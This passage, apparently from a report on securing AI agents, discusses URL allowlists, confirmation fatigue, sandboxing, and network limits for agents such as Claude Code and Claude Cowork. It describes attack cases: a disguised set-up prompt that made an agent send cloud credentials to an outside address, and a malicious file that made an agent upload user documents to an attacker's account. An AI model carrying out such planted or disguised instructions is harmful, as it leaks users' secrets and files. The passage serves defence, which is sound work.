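OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted websites, though simpler, isn't enough. Some trusted sites forward visitors to other sites, so data could pass through a trusted address to an attacker. A strict list would also cause frequent warnings, and people would learn to click through them. Safe Url will have false alarms too, for instance on a new page the crawler hasn't found yet. How often they occur matters a great deal, given that the testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Confirmations are much more useful if users see them rarely, which fits Claude Code's data, where users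 reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests.

Chrome has a similar check, which restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones. Anthropic also recommends limiting consequences before steering the model. Its *How we contain Claude across products* describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox (a restricted environment that controls which files and networks an agent can reach), not a substitute for one. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because an agent that can't do much damage needs less supervision.

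One of Anthropic's internal exercises shows why detection may not be enough. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so there was no injection in a tool output to find, and the action matched the request. A network rule that blocked the transfer would still have prevented the theft. Anthropic has since given auto mode a similar rule, under which the checker should never approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

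Limits can also have gaps. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could connect only to approved destinations, which had to include Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its approved list. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the credentials of the user's own session. Its engineers concluded that approving a destination means approving everything an agent can do there.

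Limiting where data can go doesn't prevent the false deadline in case D. An assistant that answers emails also needs to write to strangers, and a limit on destinations can't distinguish a reply the user wanted from one that only the attacker wanted. An action check or the user still has to tell them apart.
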